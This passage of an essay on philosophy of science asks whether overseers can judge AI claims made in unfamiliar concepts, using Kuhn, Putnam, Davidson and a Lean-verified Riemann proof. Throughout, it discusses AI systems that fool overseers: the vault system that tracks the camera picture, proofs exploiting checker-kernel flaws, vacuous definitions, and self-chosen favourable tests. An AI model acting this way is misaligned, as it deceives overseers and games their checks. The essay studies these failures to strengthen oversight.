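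A mismatch is also more likely for some concepts than for others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects advanced AI systems to keep fairly human concepts of everyday things like dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people already use. It expects much stranger concepts in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones. By that reasoning, a diamond in a vault is one of the easier cases. The owner knows what a stolen diamond is, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions with clear answers. The problem they describe arises even when the judge can express the claim. A claim in fundamental physics could raise both that problem and Kuhn's.

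### From untranslatable to impossible to evaluate

Neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend concluded that people cannot evaluate a theory their concepts cannot express. Kuhn wrote that incommensurability, properly understood, is "far from being the threat to rational evaluation of truth claims" people often took it for. He thought the vocabularies on either side of a revolution always overlap in major ways, and that without this overlap no community could evaluate a theory that required it to change its vocabulary. He also held that people can learn a vocabulary they cannot translate. His own example supports him. The word "planet" changed its meaning in the Copernican revolution, but the phrase "the position of Mars in the night sky" did not, so astronomers could directly compare how accurately the old and new theories predicted such positions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

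Feyerabend thought that theories are easier to test when they have incommensurable rivals. His main example was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. He also proposed a measure of predictive success that does not depend on shared meanings. The measure uses an imaginary robot that has no senses but is given a theory and a description of the starting conditions. The theory predicts well if the robot behaves just like people who have never heard of the theory but have learned to find their way around by observation.

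This measure works as long as people's observations are reliable. In the vault, though, a human simulator would pass Feyerabend's test because it behaves exactly as a trained observer would, even when the observer is wrong. Feyerabend admits that treating people's reactions as the standard is somewhat arbitrary, but he sees no more objective alternative.

The pessimist needs two further assumptions to conclude that a judge who cannot state a claim also cannot evaluate it. The first is that the judge cannot learn the new concepts before having to decide. The second is that no shared test would show whether the claim is true in the respects that matter to the decision. A shared test is an observation or calculation that both sides can describe without the disputed concept. Kuhn's work does not support the first assumption, and the astronomers' measurements show that the second is not always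 true.

The best support for the second part comes from the vault. The camera is a shared test, but it gives the same result whether the diamond is safe or gone. Astronomers did not have this problem, because the motion of Mars does not depend on how it will look to them, whereas the AI system chooses its actions according to how the video will look. An optimist can reply that a theft will eventually have effects the owner understands, for example when a jeweller examines the stone. An event that never had such effects would hardly matter to the owner. But the jeweller may come too late, or the system may fool the jeweller too. The pessimist's case is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse and the evidence that would expose a false claim appears only afterwards.

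## The view that meaning can be carried across from the new theory to the old

Many philosophers think pessimists overestimate the problem of a judge reading an AI system's words in an outdated sense, because two people can talk about the same thing while believing very different things about it. When they do mean different things by a word, someone who knows both vocabularies can explain the difference. A capable AI system might do this itself, by reasoning in its own concepts and then explaining its results in ours.

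### How a word can keep its reference

If a word refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind, then "water" arguably referred to nothing when chemists used it in 1750, because they described water as an element and it is a compound. In that case, modern chemists could not say that their predecessors were wrong about water.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed an alternative called the *causal theory of reference*, although the philosopher Ian Hacking notes that Putnam came to reject that label. On this theory, people first attach a word to samples, such as the liquid in a particular lake, and then pass the word on to others. From then on, the word refers to anything of the same kind as the samples, whatever its users believe about that kind.

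Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". Yet Putnam holds that the first referred to H₂O and the second to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them. By the same reasoning, chemists in 1950 were talking about the same substance as chemists in 1750, but knew more about it.

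This seems to remove much of the threat from conceptual change. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen explains that, under the causal theory, a term can keep referring to the same thing while beliefs about it change, and that shared reference is enough to compare two theories. Howard Sankey argues in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* that theories about the same things can agree or disagree about them even if their terms differ in meaning.

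People can also refer to things they cannot recognise. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. An overseer could use an AI system's word for a new material in the same way. However, two speakers can know that they are referring to the same material without either knowing what the other is claiming about it.

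### Phlogiston and translation case by case

Water exists, so an old theory could refer to it, but translation is harder when the old theory was wrong about what exists. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide and collected a gas in which candles flared and mice stayed conscious longer than in ordinary air. The lecture slides *Chemical Revolution* explain that he called it "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed to let burning things give off more phlogiston than ordinary air did. Modern chemists call the gas oxygen. Because phlogiston does not exist, Priestley's name, taken literally, does not describe any gas.

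The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that whether Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to anything depends on the occasion. When Priestley reported how mice fared in dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas in the vessel, so a translator can write "oxygen" and the report is true. When he meant whatever remains once air has lost its phlogiston, the phrase referred to nothing. A translator therefore has to translate the phrase case by case. Hartry Field made a related argument about Newton's word "mass".

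Sorting the cases is not always easy. Suppose a chemist had written that dephlogisticated air feeds a flame because it takes up phlogiston so readily. The first half of the sentence is about the gas in the vessel and the second half depends on the phlogiston theory, but the chemist used "dephlogisticated air" once, with one idea in mind. The translator also has to know about oxygen already. In AI oversight, the overseer is in the chemist's position and the AI system is the translator. If the overseer asks how much phlogiston a metal contains, the AI system has to decide which part of the question still makes sense.

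Finding what an old theory's terms refer to may be less useful than identifying the causal structure the theory captured. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, accepts that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring, but argues that reference is not the key to defending scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly right about what the world is like. Phlogiston theory also captured part of the world's causal structure, so a judge who had only that theory could have made some correct predictions about burning, whatever "phlogiston" referred to.

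### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson offered a more general reason to expect translation to succeed. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. To treat a stranger's sounds as speech, we have to credit the stranger with detailed beliefs and intentions, but we can hardly say what those beliefs are without translating the stranger's words. If we could translate none of them, we would have no good grounds for calling the sounds a language.

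Davidson's everyday example involves two kinds of sailing boat. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You can reach it only by assuming that your friend is right about most other things. Davidson thinks that all interpretation depends on this assumption, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*.

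Applied to AI, the argument suggests that a system whose reports were entirely alien would not seem to be making claims at all. It still allows for trouble with a few words. Davidson writes that we can be clear about breakdowns in translation "when they are local enough", because the sentences we do understand help us see where the others fail. Kuhn's mature view concerns only these local failures. For example, a judge can understand nearly everything in an AI system's report but misread the word "simultaneous".

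Davidson goes further, arguing that when others think differently from us, nothing can force us to say that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs. He rejects alternative conceptual schemes because he thinks the idea of an untranslatable language fails. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that this inference depends on an ambiguity. An overseer can largely leave that dispute open, since the misunderstanding does the same damage whether the difference is described as one of concepts or of beliefs.

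The principle of charity can lead interpreters to dismiss a correct warning, because they start by matching a speaker's sentences with what they themselves believe to be true. Suppose the AI system in ARC's vault correctly reports that the diamond is gone while the camera still shows it. A charitable owner might decide that the system uses "gone" in an odd sense. Davidson allows that either the speaker or the interpreter may be wrong, but the owner would need some reason to suspect that the camera was wrong.

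### Kuhn's reply to the causal theory

Kuhn thought the causal theory worked well for "gold". People in most cultures have recognised gold, and apart from forgeries and impurities they have always applied the word to the same samples. Chemists have since discovered that those samples have atomic number 79.

Kuhn thought the causal theory failed for "water". H₂O can be ice or steam, but for a chemist in 1750 water was essentially liquid, so "water" covered less than "H₂O" does. One could say that "water" then referred to liquid H₂O, but this description uses two properties, and Kuhn asks why two should be enough if one was not. We then have to decide which properties are essential, a problem the causal theory was supposed to avoid.

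Kuhn also disputes what explorers should conclude on Twin Earth. Modern chemistry implies that a substance with such a complicated formula would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures. Explorers who found it falling as rain should therefore report that something is badly wrong with chemical theory, rather than that "water" has a different meaning there.

In the 1780s chemists stopped treating the differences between solid, liquid and gas as differences between substances. Kuhn calls such a change a *redubbing*: scientists fix again what an old word and related words refer to, using partly different samples. In his view, what a word refers to is stable only between redubbings.

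McDowell's *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, forthcoming in *HOPOS*, argues that Kuhn has usually been misread as believing that descriptions fix what words refer to, which would make the causal theory fatal to his view. Kuhn called the theory's account of names "a great advance" and thought something similar should apply to natural kinds. He accepted that it could trace Mars or the Moon through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind *planet*. He also thought that words for kinds need more than one introduction. You can learn who someone is from a single meeting, but seeing electric charge move an instrument's needle once will not teach you to recognise charge in a thunderstorm. Gravity or a magnet could move the same needle, so you also have to learn what is not charge.

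If McDowell is right, citing the causal theory does not by itself defeat Kuhn. Kuhn's critics would also have to show, for each disputed word, that it was not redubbed. *Externalism without Essentialism* similarly argues that Putnam's own view of kinds does not guarantee that reference survives a change of belief. Sankey's point still holds where a word's old and new references overlap. For example, Ptolemy and Copernicus both called Mars a planet.

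Kuhn replied to Kitcher in a similar way. He agreed that a historian can often work out what Priestley was referring to, but called this a prerequisite for interpreting the text rather than the interpretation itself. A translation that puts "oxygen" in one sentence and "nothing" in the next would hide why Priestley thought the two sentences belonged together. That might not matter to an overseer with a single factual question, but it would matter to one who had to judge the AI system's whole line of reasoning.

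### An AI system as its own interpreter

Physicists who know relativity still use Newton's vocabulary to talk to engineers, and they know when it will mislead. An optimist expects an advanced AI system to do the same. To work with people, it would have to predict what they would call a theft or an acceptable plan, and it could then phrase its answers in their terms, so the overseer would not need to translate.

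One doubt about this view comes from a thought experiment in which a system models the whole world, including its overseers, as quantum fields. The system could hold a fluent conversation by predicting how people would react to different sounds, without using any human concept in its own reasoning. Physicists, by contrast, learned Newtonian mechanics as students and do reason with it. Fluency in human terms is therefore weak evidence that a system is translating its own conclusions into those terms.

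The researcher John Wentworth defends a more hopeful possibility, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that very different minds studying the same environment will tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes some ways of summarising it more useful than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another's model. They call the two minds Alice and Bob. Both make the same predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*, but each may explain them with a different hidden variable, or *latent*. Alice's latent *Λ* is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

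- *Mediation:* P(*X₁*, *X₂* | *Λ*) = P(*X₁* | *Λ*) × P(*X₂* | *Λ*). Once you know *Λ*, seeing one thing tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* *Λ* = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*) for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. You can work out *Λ* from either thing alone.

Suppose a machine puts two marbles in each bag. It tosses a coin to decide whether both will be red or both blue, and then chooses each marble's size separately at random. Alice explains the bags by colour. Once she knows the colour, she can learn nothing more about the second marble from the first, and she can find out the colour by looking at either marble alone, so colour is a natural latent. Bob might instead explain the bags by which of several dye tanks the machine used. If his variable accounts for everything the marbles have in common, it must determine the colour, so we can work out Alice's concept from his.

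If Alice had used "colour and size of the first marble" as her variable, Bob's model might have had no counterpart to it. Her variable satisfies mediation, but nobody can tell the first marble's size by looking at the second, and Bob could not recover that size if he thought only about colour. Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result that, under their assumptions, Alice can be sure of a counterpart in Bob's model if and only if her latent is natural.

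Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, a small region anywhere gives nearly the same reading, and temperature accounts for almost everything that distant regions have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch usually does so in the second. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

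If Alice is the overseer and Bob the AI system, the result gives some reassurance that a good old concept will survive in a better theory. It doesn't guarantee the reverse, that the overseer can express the system's new concept. That would require the new concept to be natural and the overseer's model to already explain everything the two observations have in common. The theorem also assumes that both sides make the same predictions about the observations, and it proves that a translation exists without showing how to find it.

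An approximate guarantee can also fail in the cases that matter most. The vault owner gave a theft hidden by a faked picture only a 1% chance, so watching the video leaves an average of only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe, not much more than in the coin example. An AI system that tracked the picture instead of the diamond would therefore come very close to having the owner's concept, but it would be wrong every time a thief faked the picture.

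### Whether the concepts match in practice

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But the network studies the two cite date from 2023 and 2024, so the models studied were much weaker than those of late 2026.

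An earlier study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), looked for the categories that two early language models, BERT and ELMo, used without anyone having labelled them. Some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person, but others went beyond the standard ones, including a distinction between large and small numbers.

In 2026, experts could follow both the quasi-Riemann proof and GPT-6 Astra's corrections to the physics solutions. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the experts already had the concepts they needed and neither case shows which concepts the systems used internally.

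Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes what would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. Developers could not reliably give such a system instructions, because it would use its own meanings for words like "human", which might match ours in ordinary situations but differ in new ones. Attempts to read its internal workings would yield only rough correlations. Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that world, but sees only about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

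Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend partly on the thinker's make-up. "Easy to understand" is one example, since a system that does not experience effort may have nothing that corresponds to what a person finds easy. If he is right, translation will work better for physics than for many of the questions overseers most want to ask, such as whether people would approve of a plan if they understood it.

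### Checking the interpreter

Even if a faithful translation exists and the AI system knows it, the overseer still has to find out whether the system is using it. Davidson discusses a language, Plutonian, that supposedly cannot be translated into English but can be translated into Saturnian, which English speakers understand. He asks how we could know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. The speaker might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood the speaker correctly. An overseer who asks a second AI system to vouch for the first one's translation likewise has to wonder whether they have understood the second system correctly.

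Putnam's division of linguistic labour also depends on experts whom people have reason to trust. Someone who doubts that a ring is gold can take it to another jeweller. But if only one AI system has mastered a concept, overseers reviewing its claim have no other expert to ask what the claim means.

Historians check their own translations by looking for passages that make no sense. Kuhn gives the example of the physicist Max Planck's early papers. Modern readers took Planck's "energy element" to be an indivisible packet of energy, and parts of the papers baffled them. Those parts began to make sense once readers realised that Planck, before 1907, had meant only a mental division of a continuous range. An AI system that supplies its own translation may reword the puzzling passages that would have alerted an overseer to a mistranslation. Developers could reduce this risk by giving overseers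 the original reasoning alongside the translation, provided people can read the original.

Overseers can also ask questions whose answers they already know, but a direct translator and a human simulator would both pass this test, as in the vault example. People trust a physicist's Newtonian answers because they can check the predictions against observation. If the physicist predicts where a satellite will be tonight, anyone with a telescope can look, without knowing how the physicist derived the prediction from relativity.

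## The view that a theory can be tested without being understood

The satellite example suggests a third reply to the pessimists, that overseers need shared tests more than shared concepts. People can rely on an AI system's theory without being able to explain it if it keeps passing tests they can describe and check in terms they already have. Physicists and astronomers have long worked this way. In an extreme case in November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof within a day, though nobody had read it in full.

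### Predictions in unchanged words

The main premise of this view comes from Kuhn himself, who in the 1980s began to call incommensurability *local*, meaning that when one theory replaces another, only a small group of connected terms changes meaning. Names such as "Jupiter" and "Saturn", and the days of the month, kept their old meaning in the Copernican revolution. In August 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and compared the date with two sets of printed tables. The tables based on Ptolemy were wrong by about a month, and those based on Copernicus by a few days. Tycho could see which tables were more accurate without deciding what a planet is.

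Astronomers learned less from comparisons like this than one might hope. The Copernican tables were not consistently better, and for Mars both sets could be wrong by several degrees. Accuracy improved greatly only in 1627, when Johannes Kepler published tables based on elliptical orbits.

Accurate planetary positions also could not settle whether the Earth moves. Tycho later proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. With the same orbits, this arrangement gives the same planetary positions as Copernicus's. A navigator could ignore the difference, but someone who wanted to answer that question needed another test. An overseer who relies on tests likewise has to ask which part of the theory each test bears on.

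### A grain in a drop of water

Feyerabend's favourite example, Brownian motion, supports the stronger claim that a new theory can lead people to a decisive test they would not have found with the old one.

On the kinetic theory of heat, tiny grains in water jiggle because the water consists of moving molecules, which strike each grain unevenly. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far a grain should wander. If *x* is its displacement along one direction after a time *t*, the average of *x*² is

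*RTt* / (3π*ηaN*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the viscosity of the liquid and *a* the radius of the grain. *N* is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. For a grain one thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 20 °C, the formula gives a typical displacement of about 7 thousandths of a millimetre after one minute and about 14 after four minutes, because the displacement grows with the square root of the time.

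Experimenters also learned from the formula what to measure. Some had tried to measure the grains' speed and got confusing results, because a grain changes direction so often that its apparent speed depends on how frequently the observer records its position. From 1908 Jean Perrin and his colleagues instead recorded how far grains of plant resin had moved after fixed intervals. A sceptic could treat *N* as an unexplained constant and still check whether grains of different sizes, in different liquids, gave roughly the same value for it. Perrin got about 7 × 10²³, fairly close to the modern 6.02 × 10²³. He got a similar figure from a separate experiment on how the grains thin out with height in a still liquid.

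The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued for years that science could do without atoms, but by 1909 measurements had persuaded him to accept them. He already knew what an atom was supposed to be, so the test persuaded someone who doubted the theory, not someone who couldn't grasp it. The measurements themselves, however, required only a microscope, a clock, a thermometer and routine laboratory work.

Feyerabend cared most about what Brownian motion meant for thermodynamics. In its strict nineteenth-century form, the second law implied that nothing can keep turning heat into motion in a liquid at a uniform temperature. A Brownian grain does this, since friction keeps slowing it down and the heat of the water keeps setting it moving again. Yet Feyerabend argued that nobody could have established the violation directly. An experimenter would have had to follow the grain's exact path and measure the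 heat the water lost. The energies involved are around 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a thermometer's own molecules cause fluctuations of that size. The kinetic theory made an indirect test possible, using displacements that anyone could see in a microscope.

Feyerabend somewhat exaggerated how well hidden the problem was. Henri Poincaré had already remarked in 1904 that the grains in Brownian motion seemed to turn heat into motion, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists still lacked a quantitative prediction that measurements could refute, and Einstein's theory gave them one.

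An AI system with a better theory than ours might likewise tell overseers where to look. Overseers should not let the system choose all the tests, because it could pick those on which its theory does well. Perrin chose the grains, liquids and intervals himself, and one formula had to fit them all. Overseers also should not rely heavily on a single result. Early measurements of the deflection of fast-moving electrons, for example, seemed to count against relativity.

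### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. No paper accompanied it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the true length was 60,000. Number theorists had been able to reconstruct the quasi-Riemann proof for themselves, but they could not do the same with this one.

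The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is a large collection of formal definitions and theorems that experts review before anything enters it. The communities applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

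1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles, so Lean can process all of it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in the program that checks it.

Compiling the code is a matter of computing power. Dozens of people reported doing it and obtaining the same file of raw proof. But the computing power needed for code on this scale limits who can repeat the check. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he finished the job on one that Anthropic lent him, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

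To establish which theorem the code proves, the communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. This precaution is reasonable because Buzzard found that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

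The validity of the proof depends on Lean's *kernel*, the part of the program that checks each step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the kernel, and two rounds of fixes followed in August alone. An AI system rewarded for proofs that pass the check might learn to exploit such a flaw. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both that kernel and its consistency proof under close human supervision.

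The same family of models therefore helped produce both the theorem and one of the programs that checked it, which makes the other checkers more important. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote independently in Rust, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. A false proof would have to exploit flaws in several programs at once to pass.

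Sutherland and others also looked for hidden assumptions, since a file can "prove" anything by adding the conclusion as an axiom. They found only the three axioms used throughout Mathlib. As a further safeguard, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) wrote the hypothesis out in full, without using its name, and derived it from Alpöge's theorem.

### The part that people had to read

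People decided which checkers and axioms to trust and whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, and computers did the rest. In Mathlib's two-line version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The first exclusion is needed because the zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and so on, so −2 would otherwise be a counterexample. The second is there because of a convention in Lean. Mathematically, the zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function has a value at every input, and 1/0 is defined as 0. As a by-product, Mathlib's zeta function takes a value of about −0.977 at 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how David Loeffler, who built this part of Mathlib with Michael Stoll, announced a first version of the statement that did not exclude 1. Buzzard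 and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false only because of the convention. Somebody had to think of checking the value to find that it is not 0 and that the exclusion therefore makes no difference.

Before Alpöge's proof existed, mathematicians had defined the zeta function for other purposes and used the definition to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers in evenly spaced sequences. A wrong definition would probably have made some of those proofs fail. The communities could certify the statement in a day because others had spent years on it and had no stake in whether this proof succeeded.

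None of the four criteria concerns the ideas inside the proof. Alpöge's files may well contain concepts that no mathematician has seen before. An intermediate definition could be pointless, such as a condition that every number satisfies, and the conclusion would still hold if each step followed from the last. The Riemann hypothesis involves only the zeta function and ordinary numbers, so a reader who has only the old concepts knows exactly what the proof established. This is probably the best evidence that people can judge results without sharing the concepts used to reach them.

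Checking a formal statement is harder where Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard describes an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code for the statement alone. In October the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

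That evidence rules out some errors better than others. If a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would succeed. But if a definition were so loose that almost any group fitted it, the theorem would be easier to prove.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of an error that does no lasting harm. Someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may find out why.

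The harmful errors are those that make a statement easy to prove. Suppose a file defines a "nontrivial zero" as a zero whose real part is greater than 1, when the author meant to write "between 0 and 1". The main theorem would still read "every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2", which is the usual wording of the Riemann hypothesis. But the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1, so the theorem would be true only because nothing fits the definition. Lean and every other kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, but the proof would show nothing about the Riemann hypothesis.

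An unfamiliar definition can mislead people even when it contains no mistake. An AI system might introduce the term "regular zero" for some technical purpose and prove that every regular zero has real part 1/2. This proves the Riemann hypothesis only if every nontrivial zero is regular, and a reader who takes "regular" in its everyday sense could easily assume they all are. The example of the two flashes of light invites the same mistake, but here the definition is written down and the reader can look it up.

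Alpöge's release contains a mild case. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, it proves related statements about a wider family of functions, and three of these statements use the release's own wording rather than Mathlib's. Artificial Wasteland points out that two of them cover only zeros with a real part strictly greater than 0. With "at least 0" they would be false, because some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. The wording is therefore right, but reviewers had to work that out for themselves.

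Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI system can translate a written proof into Lean code that compiles but follows a different argument. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no computer can solve.

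This result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent careful people from settling what a particular sentence means. It also affects written proofs much more than theorems. If the formal statement is right and a valid Lean proof of it exists, the theorem is true even if the written proof is wrong. Alpöge published no written proof, so the Lean code could not have failed to match one.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

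Some mathematicians and philosophers think this way of accepting a theorem misses the point of proving it. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) says that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass those ideas on. A proof also gave people *non-testimonial* reasons for belief. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle each can check a proof without taking anyone's word for it.

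In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view of OpenAI's October results. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not claim to know them before studying them personally.

De Toffoli and Duede are right about what the Lean proof lacks, but accepting it does not obviously mean taking somebody's word. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and anyone with a large enough computer can run a checker on it in a few minutes or write a new checker. That person still has to trust the hardware and the checker, but this is different from trusting an expert. De Toffoli and Duede themselves note that human-written proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. As evidence that the theorem is true, the Lean proof probably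 deserves more confidence than a long paper that two referees have read.

Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Mathematicians can delete that condition once they are warranted in accepting a proof of the hypothesis, even if they don't understand the proof. They do need to understand it to adapt it to a related problem or to explain why the zeros line up as they do.

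Understanding is taking much longer than acceptance did. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which all six kernels accepted. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI models. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but still rested on thirteen unproved steps. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

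### Where testing runs out

The Riemann hypothesis suited this approach unusually well because the question was old, its terms were settled, and a computer could check the answer immediately. Overseers will often lack at least one of these advantages.

A test may exist but produce its result too late. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Tycho looked for this shift, found none, and counted its absence against Copernicus. The shift is real but was far too small for his instruments to detect. Friedrich Bessel and others first measured it reliably in the 1830s, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Other evidence had convinced astronomers long before that, but an early judge who relied on this one test would have backed the wrong theory. Astronomers could wait for better measurements, but people deciding whether to deploy an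 AI system may not be able to, and some claims about safety could be decisively tested only by an accident.

In other cases there is no shared test to wait for, because the rival theories make the same predictions about everything anyone can measure. Physicists who compare theories of quantum gravity are mostly in this position. Overseers can then check whether a theory is consistent and whether it fits what they already know, but several rival theories might pass both checks.

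This view is hardest to defend when a claim's terms are new. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge and gives a formal proof that it is "stable", using a definition of stability that covers the weight of traffic but not the wind. Every kernel would accept the proof. Engineers could try the definition on bridges they know, much as Mathlib's contributors tried their zeta function on known theorems. But the definition would give the right answer for every bridge on a calm day, just as the four-year-old's idea of a baby worked for pigeons and dogs. To find the gap, someone has to read the definition and know what a bridge must withstand. If the definition relied on concepts that no engineer had, someone would have to learn them first.

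## The view that overseers can learn the new concepts

The bridge engineers could learn the missing concept, as physics students learn relativity. The pessimist assumes that overseers cannot do this before they have to decide, so much depends on how long learning takes and how well they come to understand the concept. It also matters who teaches them, because the AI system that best understands a new concept may be the one whose claim they have to judge.

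### Learning a second scientific language

Kuhn's belief that people can cross a scientific revolution came from reading Aristotle. In the summer of 1947, as a physics graduate student preparing lectures on the origins of mechanics, he wanted to know how much of the subject Aristotle had understood. Aristotle seemed to have understood almost nothing, and some of his statements about motion looked absurd. *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* recounts how the text then suddenly made sense to him. Kuhn had been reading "motion" as a change of place, but Aristotle's word covered changes of quality in general, including a child's growth into an adult, and a falling stone was just one case. Kuhn later wrote that he did not become an Aristotelian physicist but "had to some extent learned to think like one".

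The feeling of everything "clicking into place" that Christiano and colleagues mention can mislead, however. In *Kuhn, Paradigms, and Aristotle's Physics* (2020), the Aristotle scholar Christopher Byrne argues that Kuhn was "deeply wrong" about the principles of Aristotle's physics. For instance, Kuhn treated an object's place as one of its qualities, whereas Aristotle put places and qualities in different categories. If Byrne is right, Kuhn had his breakthrough while still misunderstanding part of the text.

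Kuhn at first described what he had done as a kind of translation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later decided that it was more like becoming bilingual. A bilingual person only has to use each vocabulary correctly and keep the two separate, without finding matching terms as a translator must. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, points out that physics students have to stop inferring, as Aristotle did, that if an object is moving, something must be causing its motion. An overseer who still made that inference would wrongly conclude, from a Newtonian report that a space probe is moving at constant speed, that an engine is running.

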